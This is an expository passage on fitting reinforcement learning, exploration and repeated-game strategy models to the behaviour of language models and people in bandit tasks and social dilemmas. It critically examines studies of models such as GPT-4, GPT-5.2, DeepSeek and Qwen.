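In a bandit task, one player chooses repeatedly among options, or arms, whose rewards are random and unknown at first. This is the simplest test of a learning model because there is no adapting opponent, so the model doesn't have to describe how the player predicts anyone else's moves. The experimenter sets the payoffs, and the player's choices can't change them. The player usually sees only the reward from the arm it chose, so it sometimes has to leave a good arm to find out whether another is better.

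### The Rescorla-Wagner model

The standard learning model for bandits comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972. The player keeps a value V for each arm. After choosing arm a and receiving reward r, it changes that arm's value to

V(a) + α(r − V(a)),

where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and the gap r − V(a) is the prediction error. With α = 0.2 and a starting value of 0, a reward of 1 raises the value to 0.2, and a round without reward then lowers it to 0.16. The values of the other arms stay as they were. A softmax rule, which is another name for EWA's logit rule, turns the values into choice probabilities with a sensitivity λ.

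Rescorla-Wagner is almost a special case of EWA. If δ = 0, ρ = φ and the experience weight starts at 1/(1 − φ), the weight never changes. The attraction of the chosen action then moves a fraction 1 − φ of the way to the latest payoff, so 1 − φ is the learning rate. EWA also shrinks the attraction of every other action by the factor φ, which Rescorla-Wagner does not. The "forgetting Q-learning" model of Zhu and colleagues shrinks them too, and matches this case of EWA exactly. With a learning rate of 0.2, an arm valued at 0.5 and not chosen for ten rounds is still valued at 0.5 under Rescorla-Wagner, but at about 0.05 under the forgetting model. If the player then returns to that arm, the choice looks more like random noise under the forgetting model.

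### Agents that rarely switch

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted this learning model to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The prompt cast the language model as a space explorer looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y, listed its earlier trips and what it had found, and allowed a one-token answer. Both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time in one condition, while in the other X yielded it three-quarters of the time and Y a quarter. Each language model played 200 runs of 100 rounds in each condition at each of four temperatures, which set how random its output was. The table gives results at temperature 0, in per cent.

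| | DeepSeek | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal arms: switched after an unrewarded choice | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Equal arms: runs with at least 80 per cent of choices on one arm | 97 | 90 | 95 |
| Unequal arms: chose the better arm | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Unequal arms: switched after an unrewarded choice | 2 | 10 | 1 |

Averaging over runs hides this behaviour. In one setting with two equal arms, DeepSeek chose each arm half the time overall, as people had in an earlier experiment. But the share of choices going to a given arm had a standard deviation of 0.45 across runs, close to the 0.5 that would result if every run used only one arm. For people, the standard deviation was 0.18.

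The fitted learning rates were low, at 0.09 to 0.22 with equal arms and 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. The researchers allowed the sensitivity to range from 0 to 5, and nearly every estimate came out above 4.98. They interpret this as "genuine over-determinism", not an artifact of the upper limit, but they later concede that a richer model might show whether the estimates near the limit reflect real determinism or misspecification.

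A sensitivity of 5 is not very high if a reward counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An arm that gives a reward a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25, and an arm that has never given one has its starting value of 0. At λ = 5, the player picks the first arm with probability 0.78, so its chance of staying with that arm for 50 rounds is about three in a million. The player would need a sensitivity of about 14 to switch after only 3 per cent of failures. The agents' choices were therefore even more regular than the fitted model could express.

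The limit on sensitivity also affects the estimated learning rate. Suppose an agent always stays with an arm that pays a quarter of the time. With λ fixed at 5 and a learning rate of 1, the arm's value drops to 0 after every failure, and the model then gives each arm a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean probability of the agent's choices is 0.59. A learning rate of 0.1 holds the value near 0.25 and raises that mean to 0.76, so the fit will favour a low learning rate whether or not the agent learns slowly. With no limit on λ, a very sensitive player with any learning rate below 1 would stay with the first arm that paid, because that arm's value would never fall back to 0. The evaluator could not then estimate the learning rate at all. Wang and colleagues found that the estimated learning rates were highly reliable, but a bias caused by the limit would also recur reliably.

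A rule with no learning rate reproduces much of the table. Under this rule, the agent starts with X, switches after every failure until it gets its first reward, and then never switches again. With equal arms, it would switch after about 4 per cent of failures. With unequal arms, it would switch after about 2 per cent of failures and choose the better arm about 92 per cent of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini come close to these figures. The rule is still too rigid, because with equal arms it would settle within ten rounds in 94 per cent of runs, whereas only about two-thirds of DeepSeek and Gemini runs kept to one arm after a warm-up period. But the summary figures alone give little reason to favour a slow, deterministic learner over an agent that stops exploring after its first reward.

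The language models nearly always started with X, which came first in the prompt and was also the better arm in the unequal condition. The fitted model cannot represent this bias because it gives both arms the same starting value and has no term for position. If the experimenters had made Y the better arm, the rule just described would have settled on it in only 69 per cent of runs. Swapping the arms would be an easy way to test how much the language models' success depended on the order of the options.

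Invalid answers complicate the one clear exception, Gemini at temperature 2 with unequal arms. Its average reward fell to 50, its choice of the better arm to 65 per cent, and its fitted sensitivity to 0.93. Wang and colleagues counted any answer other than X or Y as an unrewarded failure and kept it in the analysis. They attribute the lower reward to these invalid answers, which they put at around 2 per cent. But an agent that chose the better arm 65 per cent of the time and the worse arm otherwise would have averaged 57.5. Invalid answers could explain the difference only if they made up roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the total, depending on how they were coded. In that case, the low sensitivity would mostly reflect formatting errors, which an evaluator could easily mistake for exploration.

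The task may also matter. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a different model to a betting task and found that DeepSeek's choices were highly deterministic, while Gemini's were more variable.

### Exploration by people and by language models

A player can explore by choosing somewhat at random, or it can deliberately try the arms it knows least about. Psychologists call these random and directed exploration. Rescorla-Wagner has no measure of uncertainty, so it can represent only the random kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used a model with room for both. The probability of choosing arm k is proportional to

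exp(λ[Q_k + bS_k + cR_k]),

where Q_k is the player's estimate of the arm's average reward, S_k is its uncertainty about that estimate, and R_k is 1 if the player chose the arm in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A positive b means directed exploration, a positive c means a tendency to repeat, and a low λ means random exploration.

This model assumes that the player updates Q and S as an ideal statistician would, giving each observation less weight as the player becomes more certain, so it does not estimate a learning rate. In the simpler of the two tasks, this implies learning rates of 0.91, 0.48 and 0.32 for the first three observations of an arm. If an agent learns too slowly or too fast, the error can only appear in the fitted values of λ, b or c.

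The simpler task had two arms with fixed average rewards and lasted ten rounds. The harder one had four arms whose averages drifted over 300 rounds. Zhang and colleagues used existing data from 45 people on the first task and 31 on the second, and gave both tasks to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the two-armed task, making the language models reason before answering raised both b and λ, so they explored more deliberately and less randomly. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high reasoning setting, had a b of 2.56, compared with 1.08 for people. On the four-armed task, people had a b of 0.88 and every language model had a negative b, which would mean it avoided uncertain arms.

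Before interpreting these numbers, the researchers ran a recovery study with 100 simulated players on the four-armed task. The average true and recovered values were 0.168 and 0.171 for λ, 0.879 and 0.872 for b, and 5.450 and 5.412 for c. The true values all came from the human estimates, so the study shows that the method works for players like people but leaves open whether it can recover a b of −8 from the 15 runs that each language model played.

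Zhang and colleagues treat the fit as a projection, which finds the values of λ, b and c that best match the agent's observed choices. They do not claim that a language model carries out the calculations in their equations, and two agents can have similar fitted values while choosing by different processes. To test whether the values are meaningful for players outside the model family, they fitted the model to the choices of three standard bandit algorithms whose rules they knew.

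One of these, epsilon-greedy, picks the arm with the best average so far but chooses at random in a fixed share of rounds. As that share rose from 0 to 0.9 in a two-armed task, the estimate of λ fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.01, as a measure of random exploration should. But the estimate of b fell from 3.3 to −4.5 and eventually reached 27, even though epsilon-greedy does not use uncertainty to choose. The highest values are partly an effect of scale, because the model multiplies b by λ. When λ is 0.012, a b of 27 adds only 0.32 per unit of uncertainty.

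The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) provides a more direct test because it adds a bonus to arms with more uncertain values. Its fitted b was 1.40 in the two-armed task, which correctly indicates directed exploration, but −9.98 in the four-armed task, which would indicate strong avoidance of uncertainty. This is probably because UCB and the fitted model measure uncertainty differently. UCB's measure depends mainly on how often it has tried an arm. The fitted model assumes that the arms' rewards drift, so its uncertainty about an arm grows while the player doesn't choose it. A player that treats the arms as stable will leave some of them untried for long periods and so appear to avoid uncertainty.

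The language models' negative estimates could have the same cause. The models were told that the machines provide "uncertain rewards over time", but not that the average rewards drift. Zhang and colleagues observe that both UCB and the language models committed to certain arms early, as though the rewards were fixed. The evidence supports the conclusion that the language models adapted to drift less well than people did, but not that they disliked uncertainty.

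Other conclusions depend on which terms the model includes. The researchers also fitted a simpler version with λ alone. The table compares the two fits for the four-armed task.

| Player | λ, simple model | λ, full model | b, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.142 | 0.094 | −7.98 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.243 | 0.103 | −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 0.223 | 0.109 | −2.93 |
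| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.257 | 0.135 | −2.46 |
| UCB | 0.143 | 0.057 | −9.98 |

Under the full learning model, all 11 versions of the language models explore more randomly than people, but under the simple learning model, nine of the 11 explore less randomly than people. The effect of reasoning in the two-armed task also depends on which learning model is fitted. The researchers could compare five language models with more and less reasoning. With more reasoning, λ rose in all five under the full learning model but fell in three of them under the simple one.

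Held-out data give some grounds for choosing between the versions. In the two-armed task, the simple model assigned a geometric mean probability of 0.70 to the choices in held-out DeepSeek-R1 runs, compared with 0.82 for the full model. A third model, in which total uncertainty affects how strongly an arm's higher value attracts choices, reached 0.85. The extra terms evidently capture something about R1's choices. But the UCB result shows that better prediction doesn't mean b measures what its name suggests.

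Zhang and colleagues also fitted another family of models, taken from earlier work on human exploration, which measures how fast random variation fades as a player gains experience with an arm. In these fits, o3-mini was among the players that explore too little, although the full model had estimated more directed exploration for it than for people. The two results are compatible, because an agent can try uncertain arms on purpose and then commit too soon. But an evaluator who fitted only one of the two families would have described the agent quite differently depending on which one they chose.

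### Similar averages from different rules

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between options A and B for 100 rounds. Players saw both the payoff they received and the one they had forgone. In tasks 1 and 2, B had a rare but large payoff. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of choices that went to B.

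| Task | A pays | B pays | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, or −10 one time in ten | 71 | 74 to 90 |
| 2 | 0 | −1, or 10 one time in ten | 28 | 14 to 49 |
| 3 | 6 or 0, equally often | 8 when A pays 6, otherwise 0 | 91 | 59 to 96 |
| 4 | 6 or 0, equally often | 9 when A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 65 | 50 to 61 |

In task 1, option B loses 0.1 points a round on average, and in task 2 it gains 0.1. People and language models mostly chose the worse option in both tasks, as if they gave too little weight to rare events. Both groups also did better in task 3, where B never gives fewer points than A, than in task 4. An evaluator who compared only these averages would conclude that the language models had learned much as people do.

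Language models and people responded differently to recent outcomes. The language models mostly picked whichever option had just done better. In task 1, B does better in nine rounds out of ten, so a player who remembers only the last round will seem to neglect rare losses. After a loss of 10, the language models moved sharply away from B, but this effect had almost disappeared one round later. When people had chosen A and then saw B lose 10, they chose B in the next round 58 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when B had gained 1. A surprise made them more likely to switch, even to the option that had just done badly. Their response to a rare event was weakest three rounds later and then strengthened again, peaking 12 to 15 rounds after the event in earlier research. Neither Rescorla-Wagner nor EWA with fixed parameters can produce the patterns in people's choices, because in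 both models a bad payoff makes an option less attractive and its influence only fades with time.

Horowitz and Plonsky counted how often each player's choices matched three simple rules, rather than fitting parameters. The recency rule picks the option that had the higher payoff in the last round, which corresponds to δ = 1 and φ = 0 in EWA. Win-stay lose-shift here counts any positive payoff as a win and ignores the forgone payoff. Fictitious play picks the option with the higher average payoff so far.

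They conclude that a strong recency bias drives the language models' choices, but tasks 1 and 4 provide little evidence for recency over win-stay lose-shift because both rules fit very well. In task 1, GPT-4o mini matched both rules in 98 per cent of choices when each prompt listed the full history. The two rules disagree there only if the player has just chosen A in a round where B would have lost 10. Task 2 separates them because a win-stay lose-shift player never gets a positive payoff from A and so keeps leaving it. With the full list in each prompt, GPT-4o mini matched recency in 76 per cent of choices and win-stay lose-shift in 44 per cent. When the history came only as earlier messages in a chat, the figures were 56 and 92 per cent. The model therefore seemed to use forgone payoffs when given the full list and ignore them in the chat version. Its average over all four tasks in the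 chat version also favours win-stay lose-shift.

### Older findings and newer models

*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reported a human-like bias in language models. It fitted a version of Rescorla-Wagner with separate learning rates for results that were better and worse than expected. For Claude 1.2 choosing between slot machines, the rate was 0.86 for better results and 0.08 for worse ones. The asymmetry reversed for forgone payoffs, with the model learning more from those that were worse than expected. It disappeared when the model was told that somebody else had made the choice. Seven other models of the time also updated asymmetrically.

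The researchers also trained small networks solely to earn as much as possible in such tasks, and these networks showed the same asymmetries. The researchers suggest that the pattern may be a reasonable strategy rather than an error, but concede that some other process could have produced it.

Simple repetition is one possible explanation. Suppose a player's learning rate is 0.86 for outcomes better than expected and 0.08 for outcomes worse than expected, and its estimate for each arm starts at 0.25. One payment of 0.5 dollars raises its estimate for that arm to about 0.47, and it then takes eight failures in a row to bring the estimate below 0.25. Such a player stays with an arm through a long losing streak, and so does a player that just repeats its last choice. If the fitted model has one learning rate, this persistence will appear as slow learning, and if it has two, as optimism. If the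 model has a term for repetition, the same choices can appear as a habit. Neither Schubert and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included such a term.

In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) trained GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on fixed sets of options and then offered them new combinations. In four of five tasks, the language models tended to prefer options that had beaten their original partners, sometimes over options that paid more. This suggests that they had stored each option's value relative to its partners. A fitted model that mixed relative and absolute values usually described the choices best. But a fitted model with no relative values could partly reproduce the bias if it had two learning rates, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to its tendency to repeat earlier choices. The fitted position term showed that the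 language models also favoured whichever option the prompt listed first. Sensitivity estimates averaged about 20 during training, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, which is further evidence that a limit of 5 is too low.

Nobody seems to have repeated either of these fits on newer models. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 more recent models overrated the chance of good outcomes and that Anthropic's two frontier models underrated it. But it measured stated probabilities, which need not match how a model learns from rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that language models explored much more when rewards were negative than when equivalent rewards were positive. The experiment used few repetitions, so its findings are tentative. The paper suggests that training data leads the models to expect rewards on a certain scale. A Rescorla-Wagner player with starting values of 0 would behave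 the same way, since negative rewards would soon make every arm it tried look worse than the untried ones. Fixing the starting values at 0 is therefore an assumption about the agent, which an evaluator can test by changing the scale of the rewards.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent fits, and its models include the GPT-5 family. Players sampled four buttons, one of which showed red 90 per cent of the time and the others half the time, and then had to name the unusual one. Sampling earned nothing, so the task cannot show how an agent learns from rewards, but it was designed to separate a player's tendency to repeat choices from its beliefs about the buttons. In each round the experimenters made up to three buttons unavailable, so a player that could not repeat its last choice had to reveal its next preference.

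The fitted model included terms for repetition, for fixed preferences among the buttons, and for memory that favours early or late evidence. For all 38 players and conditions, it predicted held-out choices better than the player's overall choice frequencies did, and its parameters passed a recovery test. With more reasoning, the language models weighed the evidence more equally and tended to repeat their choices less. The memory estimate was not very informative for players that chose almost at random, because their choices hardly depended on what they remembered.

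Guiomar and colleagues also looked inside one open model, gpt-oss-20b. In a game where the evidence shifted from one button to another, the model's internal activity followed the shift when the model reasoned at length and stayed with the first button when it reasoned briefly. The fits to its choices had predicted both results. This is a single correlational example, but it tests the fits against evidence other than the choices. Hayes and colleagues had earlier looked inside gemma-7b, an open model without fine-tuning, during one of their bandit tasks. Differences in relative value predicted the activity of 72 per cent of the units in its final hidden layer when the prompt explicitly compared the options' payoffs, and 3 per cent when it did not.

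## Matching language models' play to lists of known strategies

In a repeated game with one partner, unlike in a bandit task, a choice affects what happens next because the partner responds to it. Learning models that score single actions handle this badly. Suppose a player who has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It earns 5 points for the defection and 0 in the next round, when the partner retaliates. Two rounds of cooperation would have earned 6, so defecting earned the player one point less. Yet a reinforcement model adds 5 to the score for defection and 0 to the score for cooperation.

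Economists who study the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually assume that people choose among whole strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and then estimate what share of players follows each one.

### Estimating a mixture of strategies

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) introduced the standard tool, the strategy frequency estimation method. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, applied it to people playing against GPT-5.2. The evaluator begins with a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them throughout, except that in any round it makes the wrong move with probability γ, the error rate. If strategy k prescribes the move the player actually made in m of T rounds, the likelihood of the player's record under k is

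P_k = (1 − γ)^m γ^(T − m).

The first section scored rules this way, with γ fixed at 0.1. The evaluator doesn't know which player follows which strategy, so the method gives each strategy a share π_k, and the likelihood of a player's record becomes the mixture Σ_k π_k P_k. A search routine then finds the error rate and shares that maximise the total log-likelihood over all players, with the shares constrained to sum to 1.

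Suppose an evaluator restarts an agent ten times against the scripted opponent from the first section, which plays C, D, C, D, C, C. The evaluator treats each game as a separate player and uses a list containing always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The table shows how many of the agent's six moves each strategy predicts incorrectly.

| Agent's moves | Games | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
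|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C D C D C | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C C D D D D | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C C D D D C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The estimated shares are 67 per cent for tit-for-tat, 33 per cent for grim trigger and zero for always cooperate. The tenth game fits tit-for-tat and grim trigger equally well, so it does not affect how the method divides the shares between them, but it raises the error rate from zero to about 0.017, or one move in 60.

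If the subjects were people, these shares would mean that two in three play tit-for-tat. Because they are ten copies of one agent, the shares might mean that the agent picks a strategy more or less at random when a game begins, or that its real strategy is not on the list.

### When the true strategy is missing

Suppose the agent plays win-stay lose-shift, so its moves against the same opponent are C, C, D, D, C, C in every game. Each of the three listed strategies mispredicts two of the six moves. Every division of shares among them then fits equally well, and the shares the search returns depend on its starting point. The only sign of a problem is the error rate of one third.

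The method can also fail to reveal that the agent's strategy is missing from the list. For example, an agent might play tit-for-tat but forgive each defection with probability one third. The list contains always cooperate and tit-for-tat, and the opponent defects once in each game, before the last round. In a third of the games the agent forgives and looks like an unconditional cooperator. In the rest it retaliates once and looks like tit-for-tat. The method would estimate shares of one third and two thirds with an error rate of zero, even though the agent uses neither strategy.

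If the opponent defects twice per game, the agent forgives one defection and punishes the other in four games out of nine, which neither listed strategy would do. For ten-round games, the estimates become 80 per cent tit-for-tat and 20 per cent always cooperate, with an error rate of about 4.5 per cent, even though the agent's rule hasn't changed.

People may well play in this randomised way. Yves Breitmoser found that a randomised strategy depending only on the previous round fits play after the first round better than fixed strategies do, as cited in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*. An evaluator can add such strategies to the list, but a longer list needs more data. Anwar and Georgalos used six strategies, compared with 24 in an earlier study, because their games were short and a large set risked overfitting.

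### Early results on language models

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) was an early application of the method to language models. The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers scored each strategy from 0 to 1 on its similarity to the model's play. These scores need not sum to 1, so they are not shares in the sense used above.

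Grim trigger was the closest match to Llama 3's play against every kind of opponent. It was also the closest match to Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's play against hostile opponents, but the always-cooperate strategy matched their play better when the opponent cooperated more than about 60 per cent of the time.

A random opponent helps distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat because the opponent keeps returning to cooperation. It is less useful for distinguishing grim trigger from always defect. If the opponent cooperates half the time, it first defects in round two on average, and grim trigger and always defect make the same move in every later round, so they differ in only about two moves out of 100. Defection also always earns more against a random opponent, because nothing a player does can influence it, and the prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. A player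 that started by cooperating, learned that its opponent was unresponsive and then defected for good could therefore produce the same record as grim trigger.

In a preliminary test by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 2 played a strategy that no standard list includes. Against an opponent that always defected, it switched to defection within five to ten rounds. When its prompt contained the full history, it then gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50, a change that a ten-round test would have missed. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers used the ten-round window for the rest of the study.

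*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used scripted opponents and no estimation. Its models are also old, with GPT-4 the strongest of five. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift would both do this, but GPT-4's games against two other scripts show whether it played grim trigger. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each player defects.

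| Player | Opponent always defects | Opponent defects once | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 50 | 90 | 0 |

Of these strategies, only grim trigger matches GPT-4 in all three columns, but GPT-4 followed it only under the standard instructions. When the experimenters told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned the most points. When they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating after a defection.

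In the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. A player earns 10 points when both choose its favourite and 7 when both choose the other player's. People often solve this by taking turns. Against a partner that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and averaged 5 points a round. Alternating in step with the partner would have earned it 8.5.

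GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but did not normally use the predictions when choosing its own. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, it was correct from round five onwards. When they had it make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate from round five. Its actions alone could not have revealed this ability, and an evaluator might have concluded from them that GPT-4 had no opponent model, or a poor one.

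### People playing against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.8. In three conditions, the partner was GPT-5.2, which the experimenters reset before each game. People could chat with it before every round, once before the game, or not at all, depending on the condition. In a fourth condition, people played one another and could chat before every round. The table shows the estimated shares and error rates in per cent. The two-round trigger punishes a defection with two rounds of defection.

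| Player and condition | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Two-round trigger | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI, no chat | 40 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| People with AI, one chat | 2 | 14 | 8 | 56 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| People with AI, repeated chat | 6 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 | 10 |
| People with people, repeated chat | 5 | 15 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
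| GPT-5.2, no chat | 0 | 0 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, one chat | 0 | 5 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, repeated chat | 0 | 23 | 64 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Chat clearly ended unconditional defection. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people who can chat every round reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The evidence for this is weaker. The 40-point difference in tit-for-tat is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the 25-point difference in always cooperate falls just short (p = 0.06).

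The researchers warn about short histories. Only rounds that follow a defection can separate the five strategies on their list that start by cooperating. Such rounds made up 46.5 per cent of the total when people could not chat with the AI, 28.5 per cent when people played one another, and about 16 per cent in the two conditions with AI chat. Each person played 30 rounds, so in those two conditions the method had to choose among five strategies using about five informative rounds per person. The researchers therefore interpret the shares as describing play that is consistent with a strategy, not as identifying what someone would do after a defection that never occurred.

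For example, GPT-5.2's estimated share of tit-for-tat falls from 90 to 47 per cent when people can chat once before the game, and most of the difference goes to grim trigger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this shift to differences in the histories the model faced, because it cooperated in the first round of at least about nine in ten games in every condition. The forgiving agent described earlier shows how a fixed rule can produce such a shift. But the chat itself could have changed the model's strategy, because the conversation was in its prompt.

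They describe GPT-5.2 as unforgiving, like GPT-4. Without chat, it punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, and often until the game ended. But 40 per cent of its human partners in that condition appear to have been unconditional defectors, and tit-for-tat also keeps punishing for as long as its partner defects. The 90 per cent share for tit-for-tat suggests that GPT-5.2, unlike GPT-4, usually forgave partners who returned to cooperation.

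The chat provided a second kind of evidence. When GPT-5.2 stated a rule for the game, the rule was a reciprocal or trigger strategy 98 per cent of the time, and the method gave those two types a combined share of about 90 per cent in the condition with one chat. Among people who played one another, the method assigned tit-for-tat to 40 per cent, but none of their messages stated such a rule.

### Levels of reasoning

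Level-k reasoning provides a different list of strategies, ordered by how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy described earlier, each player instead replies to a mixture of all the lower levels. In a beauty contest where the target is two thirds of the average, a level-0 player guesses 50 on average, so players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess about 33, 22 and 15.

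Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether language models stay at one level throughout a game. He tested 360 combinations of six model sizes from the open Qwen 2.5 family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, versions with and without instruction training, and three framings of the prompt. The models played a single-round beauty contest and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, although the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

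People's contributions in a comparable experiment fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model which round was the last, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature. But it contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. He concludes that a model recalls a level of reasoning associated with the type of game and keeps to it, without updating its beliefs from round to round.

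The rising contributions are weak evidence for this conclusion because each group consisted of four copies of the same model. Suppose each copy does update, contributing 5 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the last round. If all four start at 10 tokens, their contributions will rise to 11, then 11.6, and gradually approach 12.5. If the fixed amount is 2 tokens instead of 5, their contributions will fall towards 5. The direction depends on the size of the fixed amount and doesn't show whether the players respond to one another. Partners scripted to contribute less each round would be a better test.

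Teo's own data suggest that larger models do respond to what others contribute. He told the models the others' average contribution. For each extra token in that average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model contributed 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, while the largest contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate conditionally. The beauty contest gives less support for a simple link between model size and reasoning level. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which is between levels 0 and 1.

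Evidence from more capable models contradicts part of the account. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round, so it must have considered its position in the game. Teo accepts this and suggests that such reasoning may appear only in models larger than the ones he tested. GPT-5.2 also responded to defections within a game, but it was not necessarily revising its beliefs, since tit-for-tat responds to every move without learning anything. Results from games that reward better forecasts are mixed. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that six models, on average, beat one scripted opponent at rock-paper-scissors but lost to another that people beat.

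### Checking responses without a list

An evaluator can count how often the agent cooperates after each possible event, without choosing a list of strategies. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen3 model and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, grouping each model's actions by what its partner had done in the previous round. They tested four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models stated a probability for each action, and the game then drew the action at random from those probabilities. An evaluator who records the stated probabilities can see directly whether an agent randomises. Without them, the evaluator would need to observe many repetitions of the same history.

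In one treatment, the partner changed every round and each model was shown its new partner's past actions. If the partner had defected in its previous game, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger would do. Fitting a standard list of strategies to this treatment could easily have missed the pattern. The pattern may not carry over to games with one fixed partner, where a model's past moves influence its partner's moves.

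With a fixed partner, the partner's last move alone is also not enough to distinguish some strategies. Adding the player's own last move gives four situations. The table shows the probability of cooperation in each, with a column for the model that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder fitted to human play.

| Last round (player, partner) | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | People |
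|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | near 1 |
| C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 1/3 |
| D, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | about 1/3 |
| D, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | near 0 |

Each strategy has a different column, and an agent with a strategy of its own would produce another set of four numbers. The forgiving tit-for-tat player, for example, would produce 1, 1/3, 1 and 1/3. An evaluator needs enough rounds in every situation, and in the human data, the two rows where one player cooperated and the other defected account for only about 14 per cent of observations. Four numbers also can't describe a strategy that depends on more than the previous round, such as the two-round trigger.

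CoopEval is also relevant to Teo's claim that models respond to the type of game and not to its details. In a prisoner's dilemma where players score 1 point each for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation, the models averaged 1.10 points in a single round and 1.77 when the game repeated with probability 0.8, so they distinguished the two types of game. Changing the probability of another round made little difference, with averages of 1.86 at 0.7 and 1.84 at 0.9. This doesn't clearly support Teo, because grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game whenever the probability is at least 0.5, and a model that worked out the incentives would have had no clear reason to behave differently at 0.7 and 0.9. Testing a probability below 0.5, such as 0.3, would show more.

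### Players who learn from one game to the next

The strategy frequency method assumes that a player keeps the same strategy in all its games, but people often change theirs. When people played GPT-5.2 without chat, both sides cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games and 52 per cent in the last three, yet the estimates pool all seven games.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder model this kind of learning in a simple way. In their model, experience changes only how likely a player is to cooperate in the first round of a new game. After that, everyone follows the probabilities in the last column of the table above. The chance of opening with cooperation is

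p = 1/(1 + exp(−(b + e))),

where b depends on the payoffs and on the probability that the game continues, and e measures the player's experience, starting at 0. After each game, e changes by θaV. Here V is the player's total payoff from the game, a is 1 if the player opened with cooperation and −1 if it opened with defection, and θ sets the strength of learning. The model rescales payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0.

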